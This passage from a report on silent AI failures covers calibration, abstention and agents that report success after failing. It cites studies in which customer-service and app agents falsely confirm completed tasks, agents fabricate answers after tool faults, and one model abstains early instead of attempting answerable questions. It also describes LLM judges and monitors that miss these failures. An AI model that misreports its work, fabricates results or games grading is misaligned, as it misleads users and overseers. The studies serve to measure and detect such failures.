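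In a second experiment, the researchers varied the wording between "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". To simulate an honest model, they kept only the responses in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. With these responses, people's estimates were closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Recognising a doubtful answer did not help the participants find a better one, because they mostly lacked the knowledge to improve on the model. They agreed with it in 82% of cases. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. Recognising a doubtful answer would still have been useful if they could have consulted an expert or put off the decision, but the experiment gave them neither option.

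This might suggest that stated doubt improves accuracy as long as people can look things up, as Kim's participants could. The newest experiment complicates that explanation. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight medical questions from the same collection that Kim's team had used. The participants could search the web and open links, and the AI was again wrong on half the questions. One group saw no uncertainty, and the others saw it in one of three forms:

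- a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer;
- a diagram of the reasoning, with a score for each step;
- red shading over individual words, darker where the model had been less certain of the word.

None of the three warnings (the shaded words, the bar and the diagram) reliably improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the AI more. The bar and the diagram made people less confident in their own answers but didn't make them agree with the AI more. The diagram also made them do fewer web searches and check fewer links.

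The difficulty of the questions may help explain why accuracy did not improve, as Villavicencio and colleagues suggest, but it can't be the full explanation if Kim's questions, which came from the same source and were also meant to be hard, left room for improvement. The type of warning may matter more. "I'm not sure" gives people a reason to look elsewhere, while a detailed diagram gives them something to study in the answer itself. Shading a few words may also make the unshaded ones seem checked. The experiment can't settle this because the displays differed in how they calculated uncertainty as well as in their level of detail.

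Like Chloe, people who used the diagram did less checking themselves because they had a warning system to consult. Chloe's warning catches 80% of the errors, but the scores in the diagram came from a model that can be confident when it is wrong.

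## Why AI models can be wrong without showing doubt

People call an AI model "confident" for three reasons. It may word its answer assertively, with no "probably" or "I'm not sure". It may give the answer a high probability, in its internal calculations or as a number it writes down. Or it may act without pausing to check or ask. All three matter for silent failures, because hedged wording can warn a reader, a low probability can trigger an automatic check, and a pause gives someone time to step in.

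In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. A user could tell from the three different dates that the model was guessing, but any one of them alone would look as definite as a correct answer about Einstein's birthday.

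A language model can be wrong without showing doubt because it calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the program around it picks one. If the model is asked for a date and the probability is spread thinly over many dates, the reader still sees only one. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) quotes the Berkeley computer scientist Dan Klein, who calls such systems "plausibility engines" rather than truth engines.

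An agent may also act or pause regardless of how likely the model would rate the action to be correct. The airline's software runs whatever tool call the model writes, so unless someone has programmed a minimum probability, a refund that the model would rate 55% likely to be correct goes through just like one it would rate at 99%. An agent that must ask before every payment will pause even at 99%.

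A model can also state too little confidence. Schwarz (2026) describes a forecasting agent, built on Claude Opus 4.6, that worked out the right answer and then gave a probability that didn't fit its own analysis.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, at every level of confidence. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

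Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions and state the same mix of confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Questions | Right (calibrated model) | Right (overconfident model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 400 | 380 | 320 |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 180 |
| 60% | 200 | 120 | 90 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 30 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 780 | 620 |

Both models have an average confidence of 78%, but the overconfident model is right only 62% of the time. Its errors are also more dangerous because more of them are in high-confidence answers. An overseer who doesn't check answers marked 95% confident will miss 20 errors from the calibrated model and 80 from the overconfident one.

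The overconfident model's confidence scores are still useful, because its most confident answers are right most often. A company that has tested the model can read its "95%" as 80%. A model that gave 78% confidence to each of 1,000 answers and got 780 right would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone find the 220 wrong answers. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and finding silent failures depends mostly on that ability.

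Training affects a model's calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Reinforcement learning, a later stage, rewards preferred answers. A chart reproduced by Kalai and colleagues shows that GPT-4's answers to multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

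Good calibration in pretraining doesn't prevent false statements, even if every sentence in the training text is true. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified assumptions, the share of such facts that a calibrated pretrained model gets wrong should be at least about the share that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of all birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to write "I don't know" instead.

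### Answering some questions and declining others

A model that can abstain may answer only when its confidence reaches some minimum. Its answer rate is the share of questions it answers. Raising the minimum lowers the answer rate, and it should also lower the error rate among the answers that remain. For the calibrated model above, the trade looks like this:

| Minimum confidence | Answer rate | Right | Wrong | Error rate among answers |
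|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 780 | 220 | 22% |
| 60% | 90% | 740 | 160 | 18% |
| 80% | 70% | 620 | 80 | 11% |
| 95% | 40% | 380 | 20 | 5% |

Requiring at least 95% confidence before the model answers any of 1,000 questions prevents 200 wrong answers but loses 400 right ones. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for a pub quiz. If the model's confidence were unrelated to whether it was right, answering only 40% of the questions would leave about 312 right answers and 88 wrong ones, and the error rate would still be 22%.

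### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing never lowers a model's score. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point. The model in the table scores 780 when it answers every question and 380 when it answers only if it is 95% sure.

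Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers use such scores to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release, so they can unintentionally favor models that guess.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) compare two models from OpenAI, where most of the team worked. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors, yet o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy.

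Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the question. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs L points and abstaining scores 0. A model with probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from answering. This is more than 0 only if p > L / (1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above some chosen confidence t, the examiner sets L = t / (1 − t). The condition then becomes

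p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t.

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point when t = 50%, 3 points when t = 75% and 9 points when t = 90%. With a 3-point penalty, the calibrated model scores 120 if it answers everything, 260 if it answers only when it is at least 60% sure, 380 with a minimum of 80% and 320 with a minimum of 95%. The best policy is now to answer when it is at least 80% sure and decline when it is 60% sure or less, as the 75% rule requires.

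Penalizing wrong answers matters when comparing methods as well as models. Kalai and colleagues had four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Errors fell in all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. It resembles the paired processors that stop when their outputs differ, and has the same weakness, because a model's misconceptions affect both runs. MIT Jameel Clinic's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* warns that asking a model the same question repeatedly measures only its self-confidence, and that it can still be confidently wrong.

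Stating the penalty for wrong answers can't give a model information it lacks about its own limits. If a model's confidence doesn't indicate whether its answers are right, it will abstain on the wrong questions, however well the test rewards abstention. It is also hard to prove that grading caused the guessing in any particular commercial model, because companies rarely publish the intermediate stages of training.

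### Questions that should get no answer

One open family of models does allow such a comparison. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 questions that had no proper answer. For example, a dog owner asks how much medicine to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A model could abstain by asking for the weight or pointing out that it is missing.

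For the open Tülu 3 models, the early stages of post-training mostly improved abstention, but it got worse in the final stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct. This fits the argument about incentives.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, had a similar problem. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two of them with the ordinary models they were built from and found that training in reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. One of the reasoning models was more accurate when it was allowed to reason for longer, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The models often expressed doubt in their working but still gave a definite final answer, and sometimes they made up the missing information.

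The models in that study are now old, and some newer ones abstain much more often. *EarthRecord* (2026) gives agents tools for answering questions about land change from four decades of satellite images. Twelve of its questions can't be answered from the evidence provided. Across three runs of each, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra abstained all 36 times. Most other models did nearly as well, though Gemini 3 Flash abstained only five times.

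A model that abstains on answerable questions gives up some right answers. On 41 image-recognition questions that need a map, Astra abstained in 58.5% of runs and was right in 98.0% of the rest. The related model GPT-6 Sol abstained in 8.1% and was right in 77.9% of the rest. Per 100 runs, that is about 41 right answers and 1 wrong one for Astra, and 72 right and 20 wrong for Sol. Under the scoring rule above, Astra scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times the credit for a right one.

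Some of Astra's caution looks more like giving up early. When it abstained on recognition questions, it had typically made only two tool calls, and in 95% of those runs it hadn't opened an image. It declined 25 recognition questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 got 12 of those right every time.

A high abstention rate doesn't prove that a model declines the right questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gave eight current models multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, then replaced the right option with another wrong one. When the right answer was available, abstention ranged from 0.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 63.0% for Astra. Removing the right answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for just two models, Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

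The small increase is partly expected, because a model that can't identify the right answer can't detect that it is missing. The questions that the models went on answering are more worrying. Even Astra picked a wrong option about 26% of the time when no right one was available. Astra did much better on the satellite questions, perhaps because an agent can look for a missing image but has no record to check for gaps in its memory.

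### Unfamiliar inputs

Confidence is least reliable when an input differs from anything in a model's training. A simple fraud check shows how this can happen. Suppose it has learned from refunds of up to $1,000 that larger ones are more often fraudulent, and it calculates the probability of fraud for a refund of x dollars as

1 / (1 + e^(−(x − 500)/100)).

The formula gives a fraud probability of 50% for a $500 refund, 73% for $600 and 99.3% for $1,000. When a school cancels a class trip and asks for $5,000 back, the formula gives a probability of almost 100%, even though the training data included no refunds of this size. The formula measures only how far the amount is from the $500 boundary and doesn't account for how many similar refunds were in the training data.

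A language model has to divide its probability among possible continuations of a text. Doubt about an unfamiliar question affects the answer only if training has made a phrase such as "I don't know" a likely response to that question.

Small changes to a question can also lead a model to answer wrongly. In February 2026, researchers put 2,100 questions about the day's news to six commercial chatbots. Stanford HAI's account of the study, *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, reports that many of the chatbots got more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions right but did much worse when a question contained a slightly false premise. A user who mixes up two ministers asks this kind of question, probably without realizing it.

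Models are also unfamiliar with recent events, because their training data ends at some point. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026 to find the month by which a model's accuracy has dropped. In the main test, the model must choose one of four options, so a guess about a month it knows nothing about looks the same as an answer about a month it knows well. The drop comes at different times for different models, and the cutoff dates developers publish are hard to compare, so a user may not know whether to expect a guess or an answer based on knowledge.

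### From one answer to ten actions

Small risks add up when an agent takes many steps. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step is 97% reliable, and the errors are independent. The chance that all ten are right is 0.97¹⁰, or 73.7%, so 26.3% of runs end wrong.

Now suppose that each step detects 80% of its own errors, that the agent halts whenever it detects one, and that it never halts by mistake. At each step, the chance of a detected error is 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024. The results are:

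- halted runs: 1 − 0.976¹⁰ = 21.6%
- silently wrong runs: 0.976¹⁰ − 0.97¹⁰ = 4.7%

The agent still completes only 73.7% of its tasks correctly, but most of the failures are now visible. Just over 80% of the failed runs halt, because an agent that misses one error may make another and detect the second one.

False alarms also add up over ten steps. If the agent also halts on 2% of its correct steps, 35.8% of runs halt, 3.9% end silently wrong, and only 60.3% end correctly. In every 100 runs, these false alarms stop 13 that would have ended correctly and prevent less than one silent failure.

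Real errors aren't independent. In the earlier figures on long runs, agents made many more mistakes after a wrong step than after a right one. If 3% is the error rate before any mistake, the 26.3% still holds, because it depends only on whether a first mistake occurs. The 4.7% could be too low, though, because later steps that build on a mistake tend to agree with it and so may give the agent no reason to halt.

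### Assumptions that disappear from view

Suppose a customer in Berlin can cancel a flight for free within 24 hours of booking. One summer morning at 11:00, the customer asks the airline's AI agent to cancel. The database gives the booking time as 10:00 the day before, without a time zone. The agent takes this as Berlin time and concludes that the customer is an hour too late. But the database uses universal time, which is two hours behind, so only 23 hours have passed. The agent deducts a €200 fee, refunds the rest and confirms the amount.

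Every step after the first is correct if the assumption about the time zone is correct. The confirmation includes the fee but not the assumption, so the customer has no reason to question it.

The confidence an agent reports can also leave out its doubt about earlier steps. If the agent was 70% sure of the time zone and 99% sure of each of the three steps that followed, its confidence in the outcome should be about 0.70 × 0.99³, or 68%. But it would report 99% if it gave only its confidence in the last step.

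*"Tiny" Silent Hallucinations in Agentic AI* uses the term "silent hallucinations" for false beliefs that influence an agent's decisions but are never shown to the user. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common they are. The invented details in *AbstentionBench* are similar, although a reader could sometimes find them in the model's written reasoning.

Asking an agent to review its finished work may not reveal an assumption it made, because by then the assumption looks like an established fact. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming task that depended on the exact name of a browser setting. Before any work began, an agent put the chance of success at 45% and identified that setting as the biggest risk. A second agent, which saw the finished code with a plausible name filled in, put the chance at 82%,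 but the code failed.

### Agents' forecasts of their own success

That example comes from an experiment on 100 programming tasks, chosen at random from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark. One agent attempted each task. Other agents, built on the same model, estimated the probability of success before the work, at three points during it, and afterwards. They could read the code but not change it or run the tests.

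The table includes the discrimination measure used earlier for warnings. Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.

| Model | Actual success | Success predicted after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 62% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 53% | 51% |
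| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 64% | 55% |

All three were badly overconfident, but their poor discrimination is harder to fix. Kaddour and colleagues corrected GPT's overconfidence almost completely by rescaling its estimates, which brought the average gap between prediction and outcome down to about 1 percentage point. Rescaling couldn't improve GPT's discrimination of 58%, because it doesn't change which tasks get the higher estimates.

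Seeing the finished work didn't help the agents judge it, and may have made their judgement worse. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the last two columns could be due to chance, though they are in the same direction for all three models.

Claude's average estimate during the work fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at the three-quarter point. This apparent growth in doubt was about as large for tasks that ended well as for those that failed, so halting whenever the estimate fell below some minimum would have stopped good runs almost as readily as bad ones.

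Changing the instructions made agents somewhat less overconfident. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in the finished work before estimating the probability that it was correct. With an ordinary review, the agents gave 72% of the failed tasks at least a 70% chance of success, so a company that accepted all work rated that highly would have accepted those failures. When the agents looked for bugs first, the share fell to 45%, and the cost per review rose from $0.23 to $0.52. Discrimination, or how well the estimates separated successes from failures, rose to 64% for Claude and 57% for Gemini but didn't improve for GPT.

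A vote among different models wouldn't have solved the problem. For 87% of the tasks, all three models made the same prediction before the work began, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right. Like the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment, the models tended to be wrong on the same tasks.

*Do LLMs Know What They Are Capable Of?* reports results that are a little more encouraging. All the models it tested were also overconfident, but most distinguished tasks they could do from tasks they couldn't somewhat better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident as they progressed, the opposite of what happened to Claude. The direction of this change may depend on the task or on how researchers ask for the estimates, which is a reason not to build an automatic stop around such estimates without testing it on the work in question.

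### Signals that models hold but don't show

Models often have better information about their own errors than their answers show, as in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues described earlier. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found something similar in reasoning models, which registered internally that a problem had no solution but still failed to abstain.

Instructions can bring out some of this information. Kirichenko and colleagues found that models abstained more when a standing instruction described when they shouldn't answer, without wrongly declining many more questions. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), researchers told models to silently estimate their chance of being right and to answer a multiple-choice question only if that estimate was above a given threshold.

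The wording of the instruction made a large difference. The one used for GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen hardly worked on Google's Gemma 3, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases with a threshold of 100%, at which a model that is ever unsure should abstain often. Gemma abstained more than 80% of the time with 13 of them. A company that tried only the original instruction might have concluded that Gemma could not detect its own uncertainty.

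Most of this evidence comes from single questions, where the model has to judge one answer. After a long task, an agent has to judge dozens of steps and its assumptions along the way, and in Kaddour's experiment the estimates were then only slightly better than guesses. For now, an airline that wants to know whether its agent issued a refund should check the payment records instead of asking the agent how sure it is.

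## How often AI agents fail while reporting success

To count silent failures, researchers give an agent a task in a simulated airline, shop or file system, then compare its final report with the simulation's records.

Advani did this with 9,876 conversations between customer-service agents and simulated customers, taken from the public leaderboard of the tau2-bench benchmark. The agents ran on eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The benchmark counts a conversation as a success only if the database ends in the state the task called for.

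| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False successes | Share of failures | Share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | about 177 | 45% | 9.8% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | about 424 | 47% | 10.5% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 15 | 3% | 0.4% |
| **All** | 9,876 | 1,730 | 616 | 36% | 6.2% |

Most conversations succeeded, so a customer's chance of getting a false confirmation was much lower than the shares of failures, at about one in ten for airline and retail tasks and about one in 270 for telecom. At one in ten, a company whose agent served thousands of customers a day would still give hundreds of false confirmations daily. A real airline's rate could be quite different because the benchmark's designers chose the tasks and another program played the customers.

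Advani sorted the closing messages, as described earlier, by searching for set phrases. "Has been processed" and "all set" counted as claims of success, while "I cannot" or an offer to transfer the customer to a human counted as an admission of failure. A failed conversation was labeled a false success if it contained a claim of success and no admission of failure. A human reader who checked 100 of these labels agreed with 92.

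The 361 ambiguous messages matter more. If all of them were also false successes, false successes would rise from 6.2% to 9.9% of all conversations. The labelling could therefore change the overall figure by a few percentage points, but false successes would still be common.

Searching for phrases can't establish which part of a task went wrong. Suppose a customer asks for a cancellation and a refund, but the agent only cancels the booking and reports the cancellation. The phrase search would probably label this a false success even though the message is true. It is still a silent failure, because the customer has no reason to check on the refund.

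False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's, with the two Claude models at 30–35%. How often a model misleads customers also depends on how often it fails, so these percentages alone don't show which models mislead customers more often. A model that fails in 5% of conversations and falsely reports success in 79% of those failures misleads customers in about 4% of conversations, while one that fails in 40% and falsely reports success in 13% of those failures misleads them in about 5%.

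### The telecom exception

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the records, and the customer has to rely on its account of what happened. The telecom tasks include troubleshooting a device, and the simulated customer can check the result independently. If the phone still has no signal, the customer can tell the agent before the conversation ends, which gives the agent an obvious reason not to claim success.

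That would explain why only 3% of telecom failures were false successes. But the telecom tasks also differ in other ways. An agent that can't repair a phone may hand the customer to a technician, whereas an agent that forgets a refund has no such obvious next step. Only one domain was of this kind, with 15 false successes, and Advani treats the effect of checking as a hypothesis.

A better test would keep the airline tasks and let half of the simulated customers look up their own bookings. If false successes fell sharply in that half, checking would be the likely cause. Companies could use the result, since showing customers the actual record costs very little.

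### App tasks and a higher figure

The phrase search leaves room for doubt, so Advani repeated the count on AppWorld, a benchmark where agents carry out tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. An agent ends by writing "success" or "fail" in a database field, so no one has to interpret a message, and automatic tests check whether the apps are in the right state.

Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs in which they reported an outcome. This figure covers only two of the four agent designs in the data, because the other two never wrote "fail". It also leaves out runs where the agent stopped without reporting anything.

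According to the published counts, 1,042 of the two designs' 3,510 runs ended without a report. Counting those runs as failures lowers the share of failures reported as successes from 75.8% to about 49%, close to the airline and retail figures. False successes made up about 41% of all runs, a far larger share than in customer service, because these agents failed most of their tasks. When they reported success, they were wrong about 71% of the time.

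The agents were also old, built on models such as GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3, so the 71% isn't a guide to how far to trust a current agent. The result is more useful as confirmation that false success doesn't depend on polite customer-service phrases.

In false successes, agents typically looked things up several times, changed nothing and then reported that they had finished. Agents that admitted failure had more often tried to make a change, such as placing an order, and tried again when it didn't work. An agent that never tries to place an order can't learn from a failed attempt that something is wrong.

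### Why model judges missed them

Many companies have a second language model read an agent's transcripts and judge whether the agent did the job. Advani tested five such judges, with several sets of instructions, on about 300 of the customer-service conversations.

The measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the discrimination score used earlier for warnings and agents' forecasts. Here it is the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5.

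The highest score any judge reached under any instructions was 0.64, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 when Advani removed the agent's closing message. It scored 0.58 with the whole conversation. The gap could be due to chance in a sample this small, but the closing message at least didn't help. The judge scored 0.63 when told the correct outcome, which even the agent hadn't known.

Comparing false successes with honest failures gives clearer evidence that wording affects the judges' scores. Both are failures, so an accurate judge would score them about equally and get an AUROC near 0.5. The actual AUROCs ranged from 0.18 to 0.30. Given one conversation of each kind, the judges scored the honest agent as more suspicious at least 70% of the time. A company that selected or trained its agents on the judges' scores would favour agents that claim success, much as right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing.

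The judges also did badly on the app tasks, where the best score was 0.54, but this is weak evidence of poor judgement. The test set contained no successful runs, only false successes and honest failures, so a judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure could still have scored about 0.5.

These judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and newer models may do better. The task would be much easier for a judge that could query the database, because it wouldn't need to infer the outcome from a conversation.

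### Why counting words worked better

Advani's text classifiers are much simpler than the judges. They count words and pairs of words in a conversation, give more weight to the distinctive ones, and learn from labelled examples which ones tend to accompany false success. On tasks that hadn't appeared in training, they reached an AUROC of about 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

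The classifiers had an unfair advantage because Advani had picked out the false successes by their wording, so a program that reads wording could partly rediscover the labelling rule. To check for this, Advani trained a classifier on everything except the closing message. It scored 0.92 when the training and test conversations shared some tasks, compared with 0.93 using only the closing message. The earlier parts of the conversations must therefore contain useful evidence, although the classifier may also have been recognising tasks it had seen in training.

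The classifier scored 0.95 on AppWorld, but that result doesn't show whether it can tell false successes from real ones, which is the difficult task in practice. On AppWorld it was separating false successes from failures the agents had reported, and the agents' own "success" or "fail" entries already do that perfectly.

Reviewers who read the 10% of customer service conversations that the classifier rates most suspicious would see 72% of the false successes, and half of the conversations they read would be false successes. With the best judge's selection, they would see only 13% of the false successes.

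The published table nevertheless shows the judge's flags as slightly more accurate, with 58% correct compared with 50% for the classifier's, because the two were tested on different mixes of conversations. Nearly half of the judge's test conversations were false successes, compared with about 7% of the classifier's. On the classifier's mix, only about 11% of the judge's flags would be correct, and the classifier would keep most of its advantage in finding false successes.

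The classifier is also fast enough for a company to run on every conversation. It takes about a thousandth of a second for each one, whereas a judge takes about four seconds.

The classifier doesn't transfer well to other work. When trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored no better than 0.70. Adding 100 examples each of false success and honest failure from the new domain raised the simplest version's score to 0.83. Someone has to check records to collect those examples, so a company using the classifier can't stop checking records altogether.

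The classifier could also stop being useful if agents change how they write. When another model rewrote 50 honest failure messages as confident claims of success, the classifier labeled only 10 of them false successes, and the judges did about as poorly.

### When the tools return bad data

Advani's data show how often false claims occur, but not what triggers them. Kaynar and colleagues investigated this by breaking agents' tools on purpose. They wrote 30 tasks that involve reading files, querying databases and calling web services, and made a tool fail at a chosen point in one of nine ways. Every task had another route to the right answer. Four models attempted the tasks, completing 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

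Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, graded each run as a correct answer, a fabrication (a wrong or unsupported answer asserted as fact), or an honest failure. Unlike Advani's judges, which performed poorly, this grader only had to compare a final answer with a known correct one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same grade in 94% of a sample of runs.

| Agent | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
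| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |
| **All** | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

Claude Haiku got more than three times as many right answers as the smaller Llama model, but about half of its failures were silent fabrications, compared with about a third of the Llama model's. A more capable agent can therefore fail less often but in ways that are harder for users to detect.

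These rates are for runs with a planned fault, so they aren't everyday error rates. If tools failed in 2% of an agent's tasks, a fabrication rate of 17.3% would mean about 3.5 fabrications from this cause per 1,000 tasks.

The kind of fault made a large difference too:

| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
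| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Every kind of fault except truncated data led to fabrication in 6% to 16% of runs. These eight kinds include three that the table leaves out. Permission denials led to fabrication no less often than timeouts, but they produced many more honest failures because the agents seldom found another way to the answer.

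The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect of truncation. In 101 of the 324 truncation runs, the agent never made the call in question or the fault had nothing to remove. If none of those runs ended in fabrication, the rate in the other 223 was about 56%.

Kaynar and colleagues say the type of fault matters more than the model, and their figures modestly support this. Fault type accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether a run ended in fabrication, and the model for about 4%. Most of the variation must come from other things, presumably including the task.

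### Changing only what the tool returns

Different faults can affect different tools and tasks, which weakens comparisons between fault types. To control for this, Kaynar and colleagues interfered with the same call to the same tool every time on 27 tasks, and changed only what the tool returned.

| What the tool returned | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
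| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A notice that the data was unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

The notice more than halved the rate of fabrication but hardly changed the rate of honest failure, so nearly all the runs in which it prevented fabrication ended with the right answer. An agent that is told its data is missing can look for it elsewhere. Because the runs differed only in the content of the reply, this is good evidence that signalled errors are easier to recover from, at least when there is another way to get the answer.

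DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the notice, but the smaller Llama model's rate fell only from 37% to 33%. A clear error message therefore does little to help an agent that can't act on it sensibly.

When agents received truncated or garbled data, they mostly took it at face value and carried on, which Kaynar and colleagues call "silent ingestion". They repeated the faulty call at most once in 91% of the runs in which the fault occurred. This suggests that repeated failed attempts are not what usually leads agents to make things up.

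### Reasoning and instructions to be honest

When Kaynar and colleagues made the same agents act without writing out their reasoning first, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. The rate of correct answers stayed the same, so the extra fabrications replaced failures that the agents would otherwise have reported. The fabrication rate reached 52% when the agents received truncated data. Writing out its reasoning seems to give an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete.

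The worst model in Advani's study, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, also writes out its reasoning, yet it left 79% of its failures unreported. It often reasoned that the requested action must have worked instead of checking whether it had. This is compatible with the finding from Kaynar's team, who compared agents with and without reasoning, while Advani compared different models, which vary in many other ways. Reasoning helps if the agent uses it to question the data, but an agent can also use it to justify a conclusion it hasn't checked.

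Kaynar's team also tried adding a one-sentence instruction to report missing data and never invent a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, with almost no loss of correct answers. The improvement came mostly after faults that produce an error message, such as permission denials, where fabrication fell from 15% to 6%. Fabrication after truncated data didn't improve (38% before, 40% after). An agent that treats a truncated table as complete doesn't detect any missing data to report.

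### A monitor that checks the numbers

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor. An early version used a language model to judge whether the agent's final answer was fabricated, and it performed about as badly as you would expect from Advani's results. Of the 118 answers it rejected, 39 were correct and only 46 were wrong.

In the final version, ordinary code does most of the checking. If the task requires a total, an average or a count, the code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved. It also checks whether the main figures in the answer appear anywhere in the tools' output. If the answer contains no figures, the monitor prompts the agent to restate its result. A language model then checks whether the agent has drifted into answering a different question. An agent that fails a check gets one chance to revise its answer.

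The monitor also supervises the agent while it works. Once an error appears, a language model reads the run after every step and can send the agent advice up to five times.

| Outcome | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 33.0% |

That is about 11 more correct answers and 6 to 7 fewer fabrications per 100 runs. Some of the improvement may come from the advice rather than the checking. The monitor used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents, and the two Llama agents gained most. With the monitor, Claude Haiku's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points, partly because the recalculation was sometimes based on a misreading of the task. The monitor also adds substantial computation, with an average of 6.4 calls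 to its model per run, while the agents took 11 steps.

The monitor mostly missed truncated data. Fabrication after that fault fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of the 324 runs, the monitor never intervened, because it starts supervising only after an error and truncated data doesn't cause one. The final checks don't help much either. In the revenue example, the wrong total of $32,000 is the sum of the rows the agent received, so recalculating it gives the same number.

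The position alarm on the Royal Majesty failed for the same reason. A monitor can catch the truncated table only if it has information from outside the faulty call, such as the expected number of rows.

### Code that passes its tests

Tests are a common independent check in programming, but they detect only the problems someone thought to test for. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* tested seven agent systems, all running on GPT-4o-mini, on 150 security-related programming tasks. It examined 1,030 usable results for code that ran and passed the available tests but was still insecure.

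Automatic security checks flagged 252 such results, and manual review confirmed 170 of them, or 16.5% of all usable results. This percentage isn't an estimate of how often agents write insecure code, because the researchers chose many of the tasks to find more examples of particular failures, and the model is old and small. The count also excludes any flaws the security checks missed, since the researchers reviewed only flagged results.

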